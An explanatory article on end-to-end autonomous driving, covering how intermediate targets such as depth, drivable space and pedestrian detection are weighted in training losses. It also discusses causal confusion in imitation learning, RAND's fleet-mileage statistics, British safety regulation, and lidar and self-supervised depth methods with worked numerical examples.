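# Intermediate objectives in end-to-end autonomous driving and their relation to safe, satisfying trips

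## What does an end-to-end driving system learn, and where do intermediate objectives enter?

An autonomous driving system turns readings from cameras, and on many vehicles also from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), into steering, acceleration and braking. For decades, engineers mostly built such systems as a chain of separate programs, each with its own job. In end-to-end driving, they train the system as a whole, using the error in the driving output to adjust every part that learns. That output is usually a planned path, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, and the part that produces it is called the planner.

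Most of these systems also learn to predict intermediate targets, such as the distance to each surface in view, the area free to drive on, or the positions of pedestrians. People want trips that are safe for everyone on the road, lawful, and satisfying to the passenger, and engineers add intermediate targets in the hope that they help achieve this final goal.

### One street scene, two designs

Take a car on a city street, a van parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van.

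In the classical design, data about the scene passes through a fixed sequence of stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception software turns the camera images and lidar points into a list of objects, with a box around the van and another around the pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds; the pedestrian will probably keep walking into the lane. Planning software picks a path and speed that stay clear of those future positions, which here means braking firmly. Control software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. If the car fails to brake, engineers can check the records to see whether the perception software missed the pedestrian or the prediction software predicted she would stand still.

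A driving system built in stages has weak points between them. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers tune each stage for a different purpose. They tune a detector for mean average precision, a score for how completely and accurately it finds objects, but they want the planner to drive safely and comfortably. Small errors can also compound from one stage to the next, and information gets lost. For example, a box labeled "pedestrian" doesn't record which way the person is looking. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can simply write down a set of variables that is sufficient for good driving.

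In an end-to-end network, the images enter a backbone, a large stack of layers that turns pixels into a grid of numbers called features. A head, a much smaller set of layers attached to the backbone, turns the features into an output, in this case a path that slows the car before it reaches the van. The features come to represent a pedestrian only if that helps the network produce the right path, because no programmer has specified that they must.

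To train the network, engineers record how a human driver braked in this scene and compare the network's path with the recorded one. The loss is a single number that measures the mismatch, for instance the average distance between the two sets of positions. The training program works backward from the output through the head and the backbone to compute how much a slight increase in each of the network's adjustable numbers (parameters) would change the loss. These values make up the gradient. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over a very large number of recorded moments.

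*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2016) describes the purest example of end-to-end learning on a real car. The team trained a network of about 250,000 parameters on less than a hundred hours of human driving, with the driver's steering as the only training signal. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time. When the team gave the network an image of an unpaved road, the road's outline showed up clearly in the first layers, although nobody had labelled road outlines. The team concluded that engineers choose intermediate criteria such as lane detection because people can interpret them, which "doesn't automatically guarantee maximum system performance". That is still the basic case against intermediate targets, but the demonstration behind it was narrow. The 98% excludes lane changes and turns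 from one road to another, and steering angles alone contain no information about braking for a pedestrian.

### "End-to-end" describes the training

According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov, who leads AI research at Waymo, said in a March 2025 interview that "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy and leaves the architecture open. The strategy requires that the gradient can pass from the driving output back through every learned component. An end-to-end system can therefore be a single block, like NVIDIA's, or have separate perception, prediction and planning modules, provided the modules pass features to one another in a form that lets the gradient through. Chen and colleagues include the same condition in their definition, a "fully differentiable" program from raw sensor data to plan or control. A system in which every module is a neural network does not qualify if engineers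 train each module separately and connect them with hand-written interfaces.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small network that turned a coarse camera image and laser range readings into a steering direction. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove a test van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Its internal features depended on the training data. When the training roads had one fixed width, its units responded to whole roads, but when the width varied, a typical unit responded to a single road edge. NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with far more data and computing power. In 2022 and 2023 research groups turned to joint systems, which combine perception, prediction and planning in one network. The best known, UniAD, won the best paper award at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference, although its developers had tested it only against recorded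 drives, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes. Companies then took up end-to-end learning, which people in the industry used to dismiss as unsafe and impossible to interpret, as Alex Kendall, chief executive of the driving-software company Wayve, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, and by then Tesla had replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Waymo (2024) announced a "Foundation Model" that spans scene interpretation and driving plans, and by the end of 2025 it had disclosed that a model trained end to end controlled its commercial fleet.

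### The combined loss

Joint systems differ from NVIDIA's steering network in what they train on. Engineers attach several heads to the backbone, one for the path and others for intermediate targets, and add up the losses:

L = L_plan + Σ w_i · L_i

Here L_plan measures the error in the path, each L_i measures the error in one intermediate target, and each w_i is a weight the engineers choose. In the scene with the van, L_1 might be the error in estimated distances and L_2 the error in locating the pedestrian. *AlignDrive* (2026), a research system, uses a typical set of separate terms for the map, detecting other road users, forecasting their motion, two parts of the driving plan, and further auxiliary tasks.

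Developers usually add the extra terms because a path provides little information for training. Six future positions on the ground are only twelve numbers, and training has to use them to adjust a backbone that processes millions of pixels. A distance target can provide a correct value for every labeled pixel. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that such auxiliary tasks give denser gradients than the path loss alone, and count them among the main reasons modern systems work at all.

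What the weights do is clearest in the gradient. For any parameter in the shared backbone,

gradient of L = gradient of L_plan + Σ w_i · (gradient of L_i)

so every target pulls on the same parameters, with a force proportional to its weight. At w_i = 0 the target has no influence. As w_i grows, the backbone becomes better suited to that target, and where the two pulls point in different directions it does so at the expense of the path.

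Loss weights depend partly on the units and type of each loss, so a large weight does not mean that engineers consider a target important. If they switch from measuring distance errors in metres to centimetres, an average-error loss grows a hundredfold, and they must divide its weight by a hundred to leave training unchanged. *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023) gives a weight of 0.5 to the car's planned positions, 1 to its velocity, and 10 and 0.2 to two terms for prediction. The term weighted 10 uses a type of loss that shrinks sharply on examples the network already gets right, so its effect on training may be modest.

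No formula gives the right task weights. Chen and colleagues call choosing the tasks and their weights a significant challenge, and researchers often inherit them. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), for example, takes all its task weights from an earlier system, VAD, to keep the comparison fair. This is sound experimental practice, but it means that nobody chose those weights for the newer design.

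### Three roles for one target

Engineers can train a driving network to locate pedestrians as well as plan a path. The role they give the pedestrian-detection head determines what happens to it once the car is on the road.

Developers may remove the pedestrian-detection head after training. The head then serves only as a training signal, and its whole effect is on the backbone, which has learned features that register people. The car does not compute pedestrian positions, so it cannot display them.

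Developers may keep the detection head running to provide output for people or for checking software. An engineer who replays the scene sees a box around the pedestrian, and a separate safety program could brake if the planned path runs through the box. The planner does not use the box as an input. Chen and colleagues found that in published systems, predictions from such heads mostly have no explicit effect on the driving decision, and that a few systems use them only for an additional safety check. A correct box is therefore weak evidence that the car is about to brake for the pedestrian.

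Or they may make it an interface, so that the planner takes the estimated positions, or features computed along with them, as input. *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes VAD as sequential in this sense because its perception outputs feed the planning module, whereas an earlier system, TransFuser, handles perception and planning side by side. With an interface, a missed pedestrian can directly cause a bad path.

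Guan and colleagues make a coarser distinction between "auxiliary supervision", which ends with training, and "auxiliary interfaces", which stay visible while the car drives. They ask researchers to report which signals were removed, since those that stay can slow the system down and need their own calibration. The second category includes both displays that the planner ignores and inputs it relies on. This difference affects what it means to say that a driving system "uses" pedestrian detection.

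### Imitation, trial and error, and two ways of testing

The examples so far rest on imitation learning, in which the system learns to reproduce what human drivers did. This approach is simple and needs no definition of good driving beyond the recordings. Its known weakness is that competent drivers rarely make the mistakes a network must learn to recover from. A network that drifts slightly off the human path reaches situations missing from its training data, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that training must include examples of recovery. Bojarski and colleagues created such examples by adding images from side-mounted cameras, as if the car had strayed, and pairing them with steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

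In reinforcement learning, the system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. This lets it learn from its own mistakes, but someone has to write the reward. Chen and colleagues caution that simple rewards for progress and for avoiding collisions may encourage risky driving. Writing in 2024, they knew of no systems trained end to end by reinforcement learning alone that performed as well as those trained by imitation. Guan and colleagues, writing two years later, think reinforcement learning is best used to supplement imitation, for recovery and for interaction with other traffic.

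Evaluation can also be open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop evaluation compares the planned path with the one the human drove, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the system plans. It is easy to run and uses real sensor data, but it cannot test whether the system can recover after drifting off course. It also penalises reasonable plans that differ from the human's. For example, if the human merged early into a turning lane, a plan to merge a little later counts as an error. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions affect what it encounters next. NVIDIA's team built an early closed-loop simulator by shifting recorded video to match their network's steering. Each time the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, they counted an intervention and deducted six seconds of autonomous driving time, so ten interventions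 in 600 seconds gave an "autonomy" score of 90%.

### From the trip to the training target

That score says nothing about comfort, and it treats a drift towards an empty verge like a drift towards a cyclist. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of a goal they find hard to measure or train on. Intermediate targets stand at the far end of a chain of such proxies:

| Link | In the scene with the van | What it can miss |
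|---|---|---|
| Final goal | The pedestrian is unharmed, the car obeys the law, the passenger is content with the ride | |
| Driving score | A simulator finds no collision, adequate progress and no harsh braking | Whatever the score's designers did not count |
| Planned path | The path lies close to the one a human drove | Other paths that were just as good or better |
| Intermediate target | The estimated position of the pedestrian lies close to the label | Whether that position made any difference to the path |

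Reinforcement learning can train directly on a driving score, without comparing the car's path to a human's, but the score is still a proxy for a safe, satisfying trip. Imitation learning is one step further from that goal because it trains on a recording, which Guan and colleagues describe as one driver's realisation under one history of interactions. Intermediate targets, such as distance estimates, add another step. Unless engineers weight the two differently, a more accurate distance to a shopfront across the street lowers the combined loss just as a more accurate distance to a pedestrian does, though only the pedestrian's distance is likely to change when the car brakes.

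## Why is a driving system not trained directly on safe, satisfying trips?

To train a car directly on good trips, engineers would need a number that rises when a trip goes well for everyone and falls when it doesn't, and they would need to measure it often enough to adjust millions of parameters. Even defining this number is hard, because the goal has several parts and the people affected don't all want the same thing.

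### What a good trip contains

On a good trip, nobody inside or outside the car is hurt, the car obeys traffic law and arrives in reasonable time, the ride is comfortable, and the passenger trusts the car enough to use it again. Some of this has little to do with the planned path. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) counts assaults and medical emergencies in a driverless car as passenger safety issues, and the committee heard no convincing plan for dealing with them. It also found that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, so some people can't take the trip.

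Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that one reason not to write comfort into code is that it depends on the person and the situation. One of his examples is a giant puddle. Driving around it takes the car into the oncoming lane, which is acceptable only if the car can see far enough to know the lane is empty. A rule against driving through puddles and a rule against entering that lane would not together determine what the car should do.

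Passenger satisfaction can also conflict with the safety of others, and training on passenger ratings alone would leave out everyone who isn't in the car. A passenger who is running late may give five stars to a car that squeezes past a cyclist, who can't rate the trip. Braking early for someone who might step into the road protects that person but jolts the passenger. In a February 2026 version of his talk, Elluswamy showed a Tesla braking well before the car ahead hit a barrier, and conceded that such early braking might leave people a little shaken. The London Assembly Transport Committee raises the wider concern that driverless cars may be convenient for their riders while delaying buses or blocking a busy junction.

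Extra caution doesn't resolve the conflict, since a hesitant car can also be dangerous. The committee heard evidence of hesitation and unexpected manoeuvres that put others at risk.

### The British legal standard

Britain has put part of this goal into law. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act separately defines travelling "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, and "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, but neither definition includes a number.

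The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the principles for consultation. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. That is still higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The ten principles include obeying traffic law, smooth and stable control, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. Under one principle, vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing risk for any group. The department left out passenger wellbeing because it thought other parts of the regulations should cover it.

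This standard is not yet in force. The consultation has closed, but the department still has to analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final text, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026) by the industry body techUK. The government cannot authorise any vehicle as self-driving until the statement takes effect. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the target for the full framework. Meanwhile, Uber and Wayve have offered rides in London since 3 September 2026 with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

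The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant figures, and a fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies by road type. Collision counts are also a "lagging metric", unavailable when regulators decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The department therefore proposes to assess behaviour that examiners can test before authorisation, and it expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

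That makes the behaviours a proxy, which the regulator chose for much the same reasons that engineers choose theirs. The wording of the behaviours matters a good deal. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that the duty to "be considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to implement.

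### Serious harm is rare

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research institute RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive before its record alone could demonstrate its safety. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock took the most favourable case, a fleet that kills nobody, and calculated how many miles without a death would justify the claim that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

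Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers could have a clean record by luck, so the fleet must keep driving until that luck becomes improbable. For 95% confidence, its probability has to fall to 5%:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, the numerator is about −3.00 and the denominator about −0.0000000109, so n comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much smaller figures for less serious events:

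| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed for 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, because a real fleet will have failures. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet with a death rate close to the human one would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before that rate could be measured to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange among safety specialists in which Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption. A company that retrains its network every few weeks violates this assumption, so it can't simply add the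 old version's miles to the new version's record.

The 2016 paper called such mileages impossible for the test fleets of the day. Commercial fleets have since grown much larger. Elluswamy claims that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has driven more than 10 billion miles, but nearly all of Tesla's cars run it under a human driver's supervision, so that record doesn't show how the software would drive alone.

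The rarity of deaths is an even bigger problem for training than for testing. Human drivers average about one death per 92 million miles. Over that distance, a car that averages 25 miles per hour and makes ten plans a second (a round figure for illustration) would make about 130 billion plans. If engineers trained only on deaths, almost all of those plans would receive the same score, whether they were excellent or merely lucky. Engineers can learn more from near misses and crashes without injury because they are more common, but a system that avoids bumps in car parks is not necessarily good at avoiding fatal crashes.

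### Outcomes arrive late and don't identify the decision

Even if passengers rated every trip honestly, their ratings would not identify which of the system's plans they disliked. A twenty-minute trip at ten plans per second involves 12,000 plans, and a rating of three stars out of five applies to all of them together. The passenger may have disliked one hard stop, a slow merge, or the temperature.

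A single penalty for a crash also doesn't distinguish the plans that led to it from the plans that were the best available. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of the car. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and about 6 metres from 20, ignoring any delay before the brakes engage. At 30, it hits her even if the planner brakes at once. In that case, the last plans before the impact were the best available, and the mistake was approaching the van at that speed a few seconds earlier.

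Imitation learning avoids this difficulty because each planned position can be compared with a recorded one. A star rating covers only the path the car drove, and nobody knows how the passenger would have rated a slightly different one. Reinforcement learning can estimate this by trying variations and comparing their results. But the estimates are noisy, and the trials include unsafe actions, which is why nearly all the driving research that Chen and colleagues found on the method took place in simulators, which can detect collisions but can't measure passenger satisfaction.

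Chen and colleagues also suggest that the gradients from reinforcement learning are probably too weak to train the deep image networks that driving requires, which would explain why it had failed to match imitation in end-to-end training up to 2024. Its early successes on Atari video games used networks of only a few layers. In one remedy they describe, called implicit affordances, researchers first train the image network on intermediate targets, such as labelling each pixel as road, car or pedestrian. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train only a shallow driving head on top. The intermediate targets thus train the part of the system that the reward is too weak to train.

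### Two billion tokens in, two out

Human driving records provide a training target at every moment, but each target contains very little information. Tesla's Elluswamy illustrated this with a calculation in both of his 2026 talks. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese write-up of the June talk, lists the input as seven cameras, 36 frames a second, five million pixels a frame and 30 seconds of history, which is about 38 billion pixels. If each patch of 5 by 5 pixels counts as one token, a unit of input that the network processes as a whole, the total is about 1.5 billion tokens. Navigation, motion and audio data add more, and Elluswamy rounds the sum to two billion. The output is two tokens, the next steering action and the next acceleration. Elluswamy calls the set-up an illustration, not Tesla's exact configuration.

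A vast number of patterns in the input fit any two numbers, so the network can learn a false cause. If a driver brakes on a windy day, the network can attribute the braking to a pedestrian or to the branches moving behind her, because the recorded brake pressure fits both equally well. Elluswamy uses shaking branches as an example of a false cause.

The ratio of a billion to one overstates the shortage. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so two billion tokens hold far less than two billion separate facts, and the network has to produce a new pair of outputs many times a second. But most of those outputs are uninformative too. Elluswamy says most of the fleet's data is boring, since most people are just driving along the motorway. A network that understands very little can still be right there by choosing to "keep going".

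### The brake-light shortcut

Some false causes are much harder to remove than the branches. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The camera records both the road and the lamp, and the lamp is lit in almost every frame where the driver is braking. A network trained to imitate the driver can therefore learn to brake whenever the lamp is on.

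Suppose a driver brakes once, for three seconds, in a one-minute video recorded at ten frames a second. The rule "do what the lamp showed a moment ago" is wrong on only two of the 600 frames, so it is 99.7% accurate. It fails on the first frame of braking, when the driver saw the pedestrian, and on the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. But when the network drives by itself, the lamp comes on only after the car has started to brake, so a car following this rule never brakes.

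If engineers cover the lamp during training, the network has to predict braking from something else, and the pedestrian is the best predictor left. A network with less information can therefore drive better. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error in open-loop evaluation followed by poor performance in closed-loop evaluation.

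Even if engineers cover a lamp, a network can get the same information elsewhere. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies networks that receive several past frames and can infer from them what the driver was just doing. If the car has been slowing for half a second, the driver will probably keep slowing. Engineers can't simply withhold the past frames, because a planner needs them to judge how fast other cars are moving or, in one of Elluswamy's examples, who reached a stop sign first.

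There is less evidence for the proposed remedies than for the problem. De Haan and colleagues had their system learn one policy for many possible causal explanations, then act in the environment to find the right one. They observed the confusion in natural imitation tasks but validated the remedy only in simpler synthetic settings. Pfrommer and colleagues control a system's starting state to find inputs they can hide from the network. They demonstrate the method on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm. Neither result shows that the method would work on a car in traffic.

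### The case for teaching the steps

If a system learns too little about pedestrians from a path, engineers can also label the pedestrians and train it on those labels. The best-known arguments for doing this date from 2016 to 2019, when datasets and networks were far smaller than now.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the theoretical case in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Shashua had co-founded Mobileye, which sells camera systems for detecting vehicles and lanes, so the argument also supported the company's business. The paper uses a standard definition from learning theory, in which sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of an unlucky training sample.

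The paper's first point is another form of the RAND problem. Just checking that an end-to-end system's failure rate is no higher than ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples. If the acceptable rate is one failure in a hundred million, checking takes roughly a hundred million examples, and the paper predicts that training will take several orders of magnitude more.

They also argue that dividing the task can reduce the number of training frames needed. They split the job of reacting to a dangerous vehicle into two modules, one that detects vehicles anywhere in the image and another that responds only to those in a dangerous position, such as immediately ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that one frame in two contains a vehicle and one in a million contains a vehicle dangerously close. An end-to-end learner needs 10 billion frames to collect 10,000 dangerous cases. The detector gets 10,000 examples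 of vehicles from 20,000 frames, because a harmless parked car shows what cars look like as well as a dangerous one does. The second module then has to learn only which positions are dangerous.

The saving depends on some strong assumptions. Someone must know the right way to divide the task, and the intermediate output must include everything that matters for driving. A vehicle's position, for example, doesn't show that its driver is asleep. Labels for the intermediate step must also cost less than collecting more driving data. Finally, vehicles in dangerous positions must look like those the detector trained on, and an overturned lorry across two lanes does not.

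More recent theory has made the comparison precise for a different kind of task, in which a model reaches its answer by applying one learned rule T times in a row, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the training data include every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on T, as long as the class of possible rules has limited complexity. When the data contain only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T. Computing time can also be an obstacle. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) recounts that, under standard assumptions, some simple rules are computationally hard to learn from final answers alone, even where the individual step is easy to learn.

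But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) also constructs a counterexample, a family of rules whose steps differ but whose final answer is the same. A learner needs no examples to get the answer right but a great many to learn the step. The driving equivalent would be a network that has to name the make of every parked car, which takes a large labelled dataset and leaves the path unchanged. So the mathematics supports intermediate targets only where the path depends on them, and it doesn't show which targets those are.

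*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in simulation on city driving, off-road trail following and video game combat. Some agents received only the camera image. Others also received intermediate maps of the scene, such as each pixel's distance, object category or motion between frames. The agents with the extra maps learned faster, performed better, and coped better with environments they had not trained in. Distance and object category helped most.

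The experiment was good evidence that a planner benefits from receiving such information as input, but weaker evidence for auxiliary supervision, where the planner receives no map. It also doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with a much larger network and far more driving data.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo, tested imitation learning with perception handled separately. A perception system converted the scene into a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, and the network learned to continue the human driver's path from this drawing rather than from camera images. Imitation alone did not make the network a robust driver, even with 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The team then altered some recorded paths so that the car drifted off course, and added losses that penalised collisions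 and leaving the road. They also hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, because the network could otherwise extrapolate that motion and ignore the scene. With these changes, the network could drive a real car.

ChauffeurNet is evidence against the claim that perception targets cure causal confusion. The network's input already showed every pedestrian and vehicle, but it still learned the shortcut of relying on the car's own recent motion. A pedestrian-detection head makes it easier for the planner to use information about pedestrians, but it doesn't make the car's recent motion a less useful predictor. Hiding that motion some of the time and penalising bad outcomes directly did help.

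### Does fleet-scale data remove the need?

One objection is that the early experiments used too little data. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data every day. ChauffeurNet was trained on 60 days of driving, which the fleet could produce in about half a minute at that rate. Elluswamy presents fleet data as Tesla's answer to the two-billion-to-two problem, and ChauffeurNet's result can't refute him because it came from so much less data.

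The reply is convincing for accidental correlations. Over millions of windy days, drivers keep a steady speed while branches shake, so a network that brakes for shaking branches will accumulate a large error. More data also includes rare events. At 25 miles per hour, 500 years of driving a day comes to about 110 million miles, which would include roughly one death at the average fatality rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used.

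The argument for more data is much less convincing for the brake lamp. The lamp lights up when the driver brakes in every car and in all weathers, so a thousand times more recordings would contain the same correlation. The same holds for a car's recent motion. Breaking such a correlation requires recordings with many moments when the driver's behaviour changes, or training the network on the results of its own driving. Tesla appears to be doing both. Elluswamy says the company searches its fleet for unusual situations and has a learned simulator that it can use for reinforcement learning.

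Large fleets don't eliminate intermediate concepts either. Tesla argues most strongly for raw data, but it still uses these concepts to select data and train its network. Elluswamy says that collecting everything and filtering it afterwards would be a tremendous waste, so Tesla first picks out interesting moments, such as a school bus or fire engine crossing. Somebody has to decide that school buses matter, and software has to recognise them. Tesla's network also predicts vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries alongside the driving action, which is a form of auxiliary supervision. In the February talk, Elluswamy described attaching such outputs during training and detaching them when the car drives. He said that learning the 3D layout of a scene helps the network find the correct correlations.

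His evidence that scale produces good driving is mainly Tesla's own safety figures and video clips of individual successes, such as a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross. Neither separates the effect of the data from the effect of the extra targets. To do that, engineers would have to train the same network on the same recordings with and without the targets, then compare how the two versions drive. Academic groups have begun to run this experiment on much smaller datasets.

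## How are depth, drivable space and pedestrians turned into training targets?

To train a network on an intermediate target, engineers need a correct answer for each recorded moment and a loss suited to the target. Much of the published work gets these answers from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each. The dataset combines footage from six cameras with lidar readings, boxes around road users, and a map of the streets.

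### Depth

A depth target is the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Lidar is the most direct source of these distances. *BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) projects each lidar point into the camera image, using the known positions and angles of the two sensors. Where several points land in the same small patch of the image, it keeps the nearest. It then sorts the distances into bins, and the network outputs a probability p for each bin. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p for the bin that contains the surface and −log(1 − p) for every other bin. A probability of 0.9 in the right bin adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

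Lidar labels are accurate, but they cover only some of the pixels, and only cars with lidar can record them. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, need only video. One network estimates the depth of every pixel in a frame, and another estimates how the camera moved between that frame and the next. Together these determine where each surface should appear in the next frame. The program collects the colours from those places and uses them to rebuild the first frame. If the depths are right, the rebuilt frame matches the original. The loss for each pixel is

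pe = (α/2)(1 − SSIM) + (1 − α) · |difference in colour|, with α = 0.85

where SSIM is a score for how similar the local structure of two image patches is, with 1 for identical patches.

This method assumes a moving camera and a stationary scene. A car ahead that travels at the camera's speed stays the same size in the image, as a very distant object would, so the network can learn to place it infinitely far away. Godard and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring pixels that don't change between frames, but a pedestrian crossing the road still breaks the assumption that the scene is stationary.

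Video from one camera also can't reveal absolute scale, because a small scene nearby can look the same as a large one far away. *CrossDepth* (Abualhanud and Mehltretter, 2026) explains that with several cameras, the known spacing between them supplies the scale. But the views of neighbouring cameras on a car overlap very little, so for most pixels the network has to infer depth from cues such as object size, perspective and scene layout. Its network's average error was 18.5% of the true distance on one dataset and 23.8% on nuScenes. When the network was trained on the first dataset and tested on nuScenes, the error rose to 26.9%.

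Recent systems also use vision foundation models, large image networks that developers pre-train on broad data and reuse. *GeoSurDepth* (2026) uses the output of one as a guide to the scene's geometry. Abualhanud and Mehltretter built their depth network on another and found that freezing its parameters made little difference, so general pre-training seems to provide much of what depth estimation needs.

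### From depth bins to a top-down map

A planner works with positions on the ground, so the system must move image features into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a top-down grid around the car. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) introduced a method for this that many later systems adopted.

In the "lift" step, the network outputs two things for each pixel: a feature vector c, and a probability α_d for each depth d, at one-metre intervals from 4 to 45 metres. It then places a scaled copy of the feature at every depth along the pixel's line of sight:

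c_d = α_d · c

If the network assigns 70% probability to a depth of 40 metres and 30% to 41, it places most of the feature at 40 metres and the rest at 41. If it can't tell the depth, it can spread the feature along the whole line. In the "splat" step, the program places the copies from all six cameras onto a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and adds up those that fall in the same cell.

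In the "shoot" step, the network assigns a cost to each cell. The program adds up the costs along each of 1,000 template paths taken from human driving and turns the totals into probabilities:

p(path) = exp(−cost of path) / Σ exp(−cost of each template)

Training raises the probability of the template closest to the path the human drove. Every step is differentiable, so training on errors in the path also adjusts the depth probabilities.

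Philion and Fidler used no depth labels, so their network learns depth only as far as the later losses require. When Li and colleagues examined an object detector of this design, its average depth error on objects was 303% of the true distance. Adding a lidar-based depth loss reduced the error to 23%. Even without that loss, the detector performed moderately well, with a mean average precision (the detection score described earlier) of 28.2%. The score fell only to 24.5% when the team replaced the learned depths with fixed random values, because these were spread across the bins and still put part of each feature in the right cell. With true lidar depths, the score rose to 47.0%.

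Hu, Chen and colleagues objected to learning depth only through the later losses, so they trained *ST-P3*, a joint perception and planning system, with depth labels generated in advance by another network. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual vehicle areas from 38.8% to 40.1%.

### A pedestrian at 40 metres

Object size is one of the main depth cues. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance Z appears h pixels tall:

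h = f · H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 40 metres is 42.5 pixels tall. To recover the distance, the formula is turned around, Z = f · H / h. If the network measures 41.5 pixels, the distance comes out at 41.0 metres, and if it measures 43.5, at 39.1. An error of one pixel therefore shifts the distance by about 0.9 metres, which is almost one of Philion and Fidler's depth bins and about two cells of their grid.

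The shift per pixel is approximately Z² / (f · H), so it grows with the square of the distance, from about 0.24 metres at 20 metres to 3.8 metres at 80. Shrinking the image, which developers often do to save computation, also increases the shift. At a quarter of the original width and height, the pedestrian at 40 metres is less than 11 pixels tall, and one pixel corresponds to a shift of almost 4 metres.

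Suppose the planner brakes evenly to stop at the pedestrian's estimated position, but she is actually 0.94 metres closer. Under even braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the car reaches her at √(0.94/40), or 15%, of its initial speed, which is 4.6 miles per hour if it started at 30. A well-designed planner leaves a gap of a few metres and updates its estimate many times a second, and the error shrinks quickly as the car approaches, so a single one-pixel error is unlikely to cause a collision.

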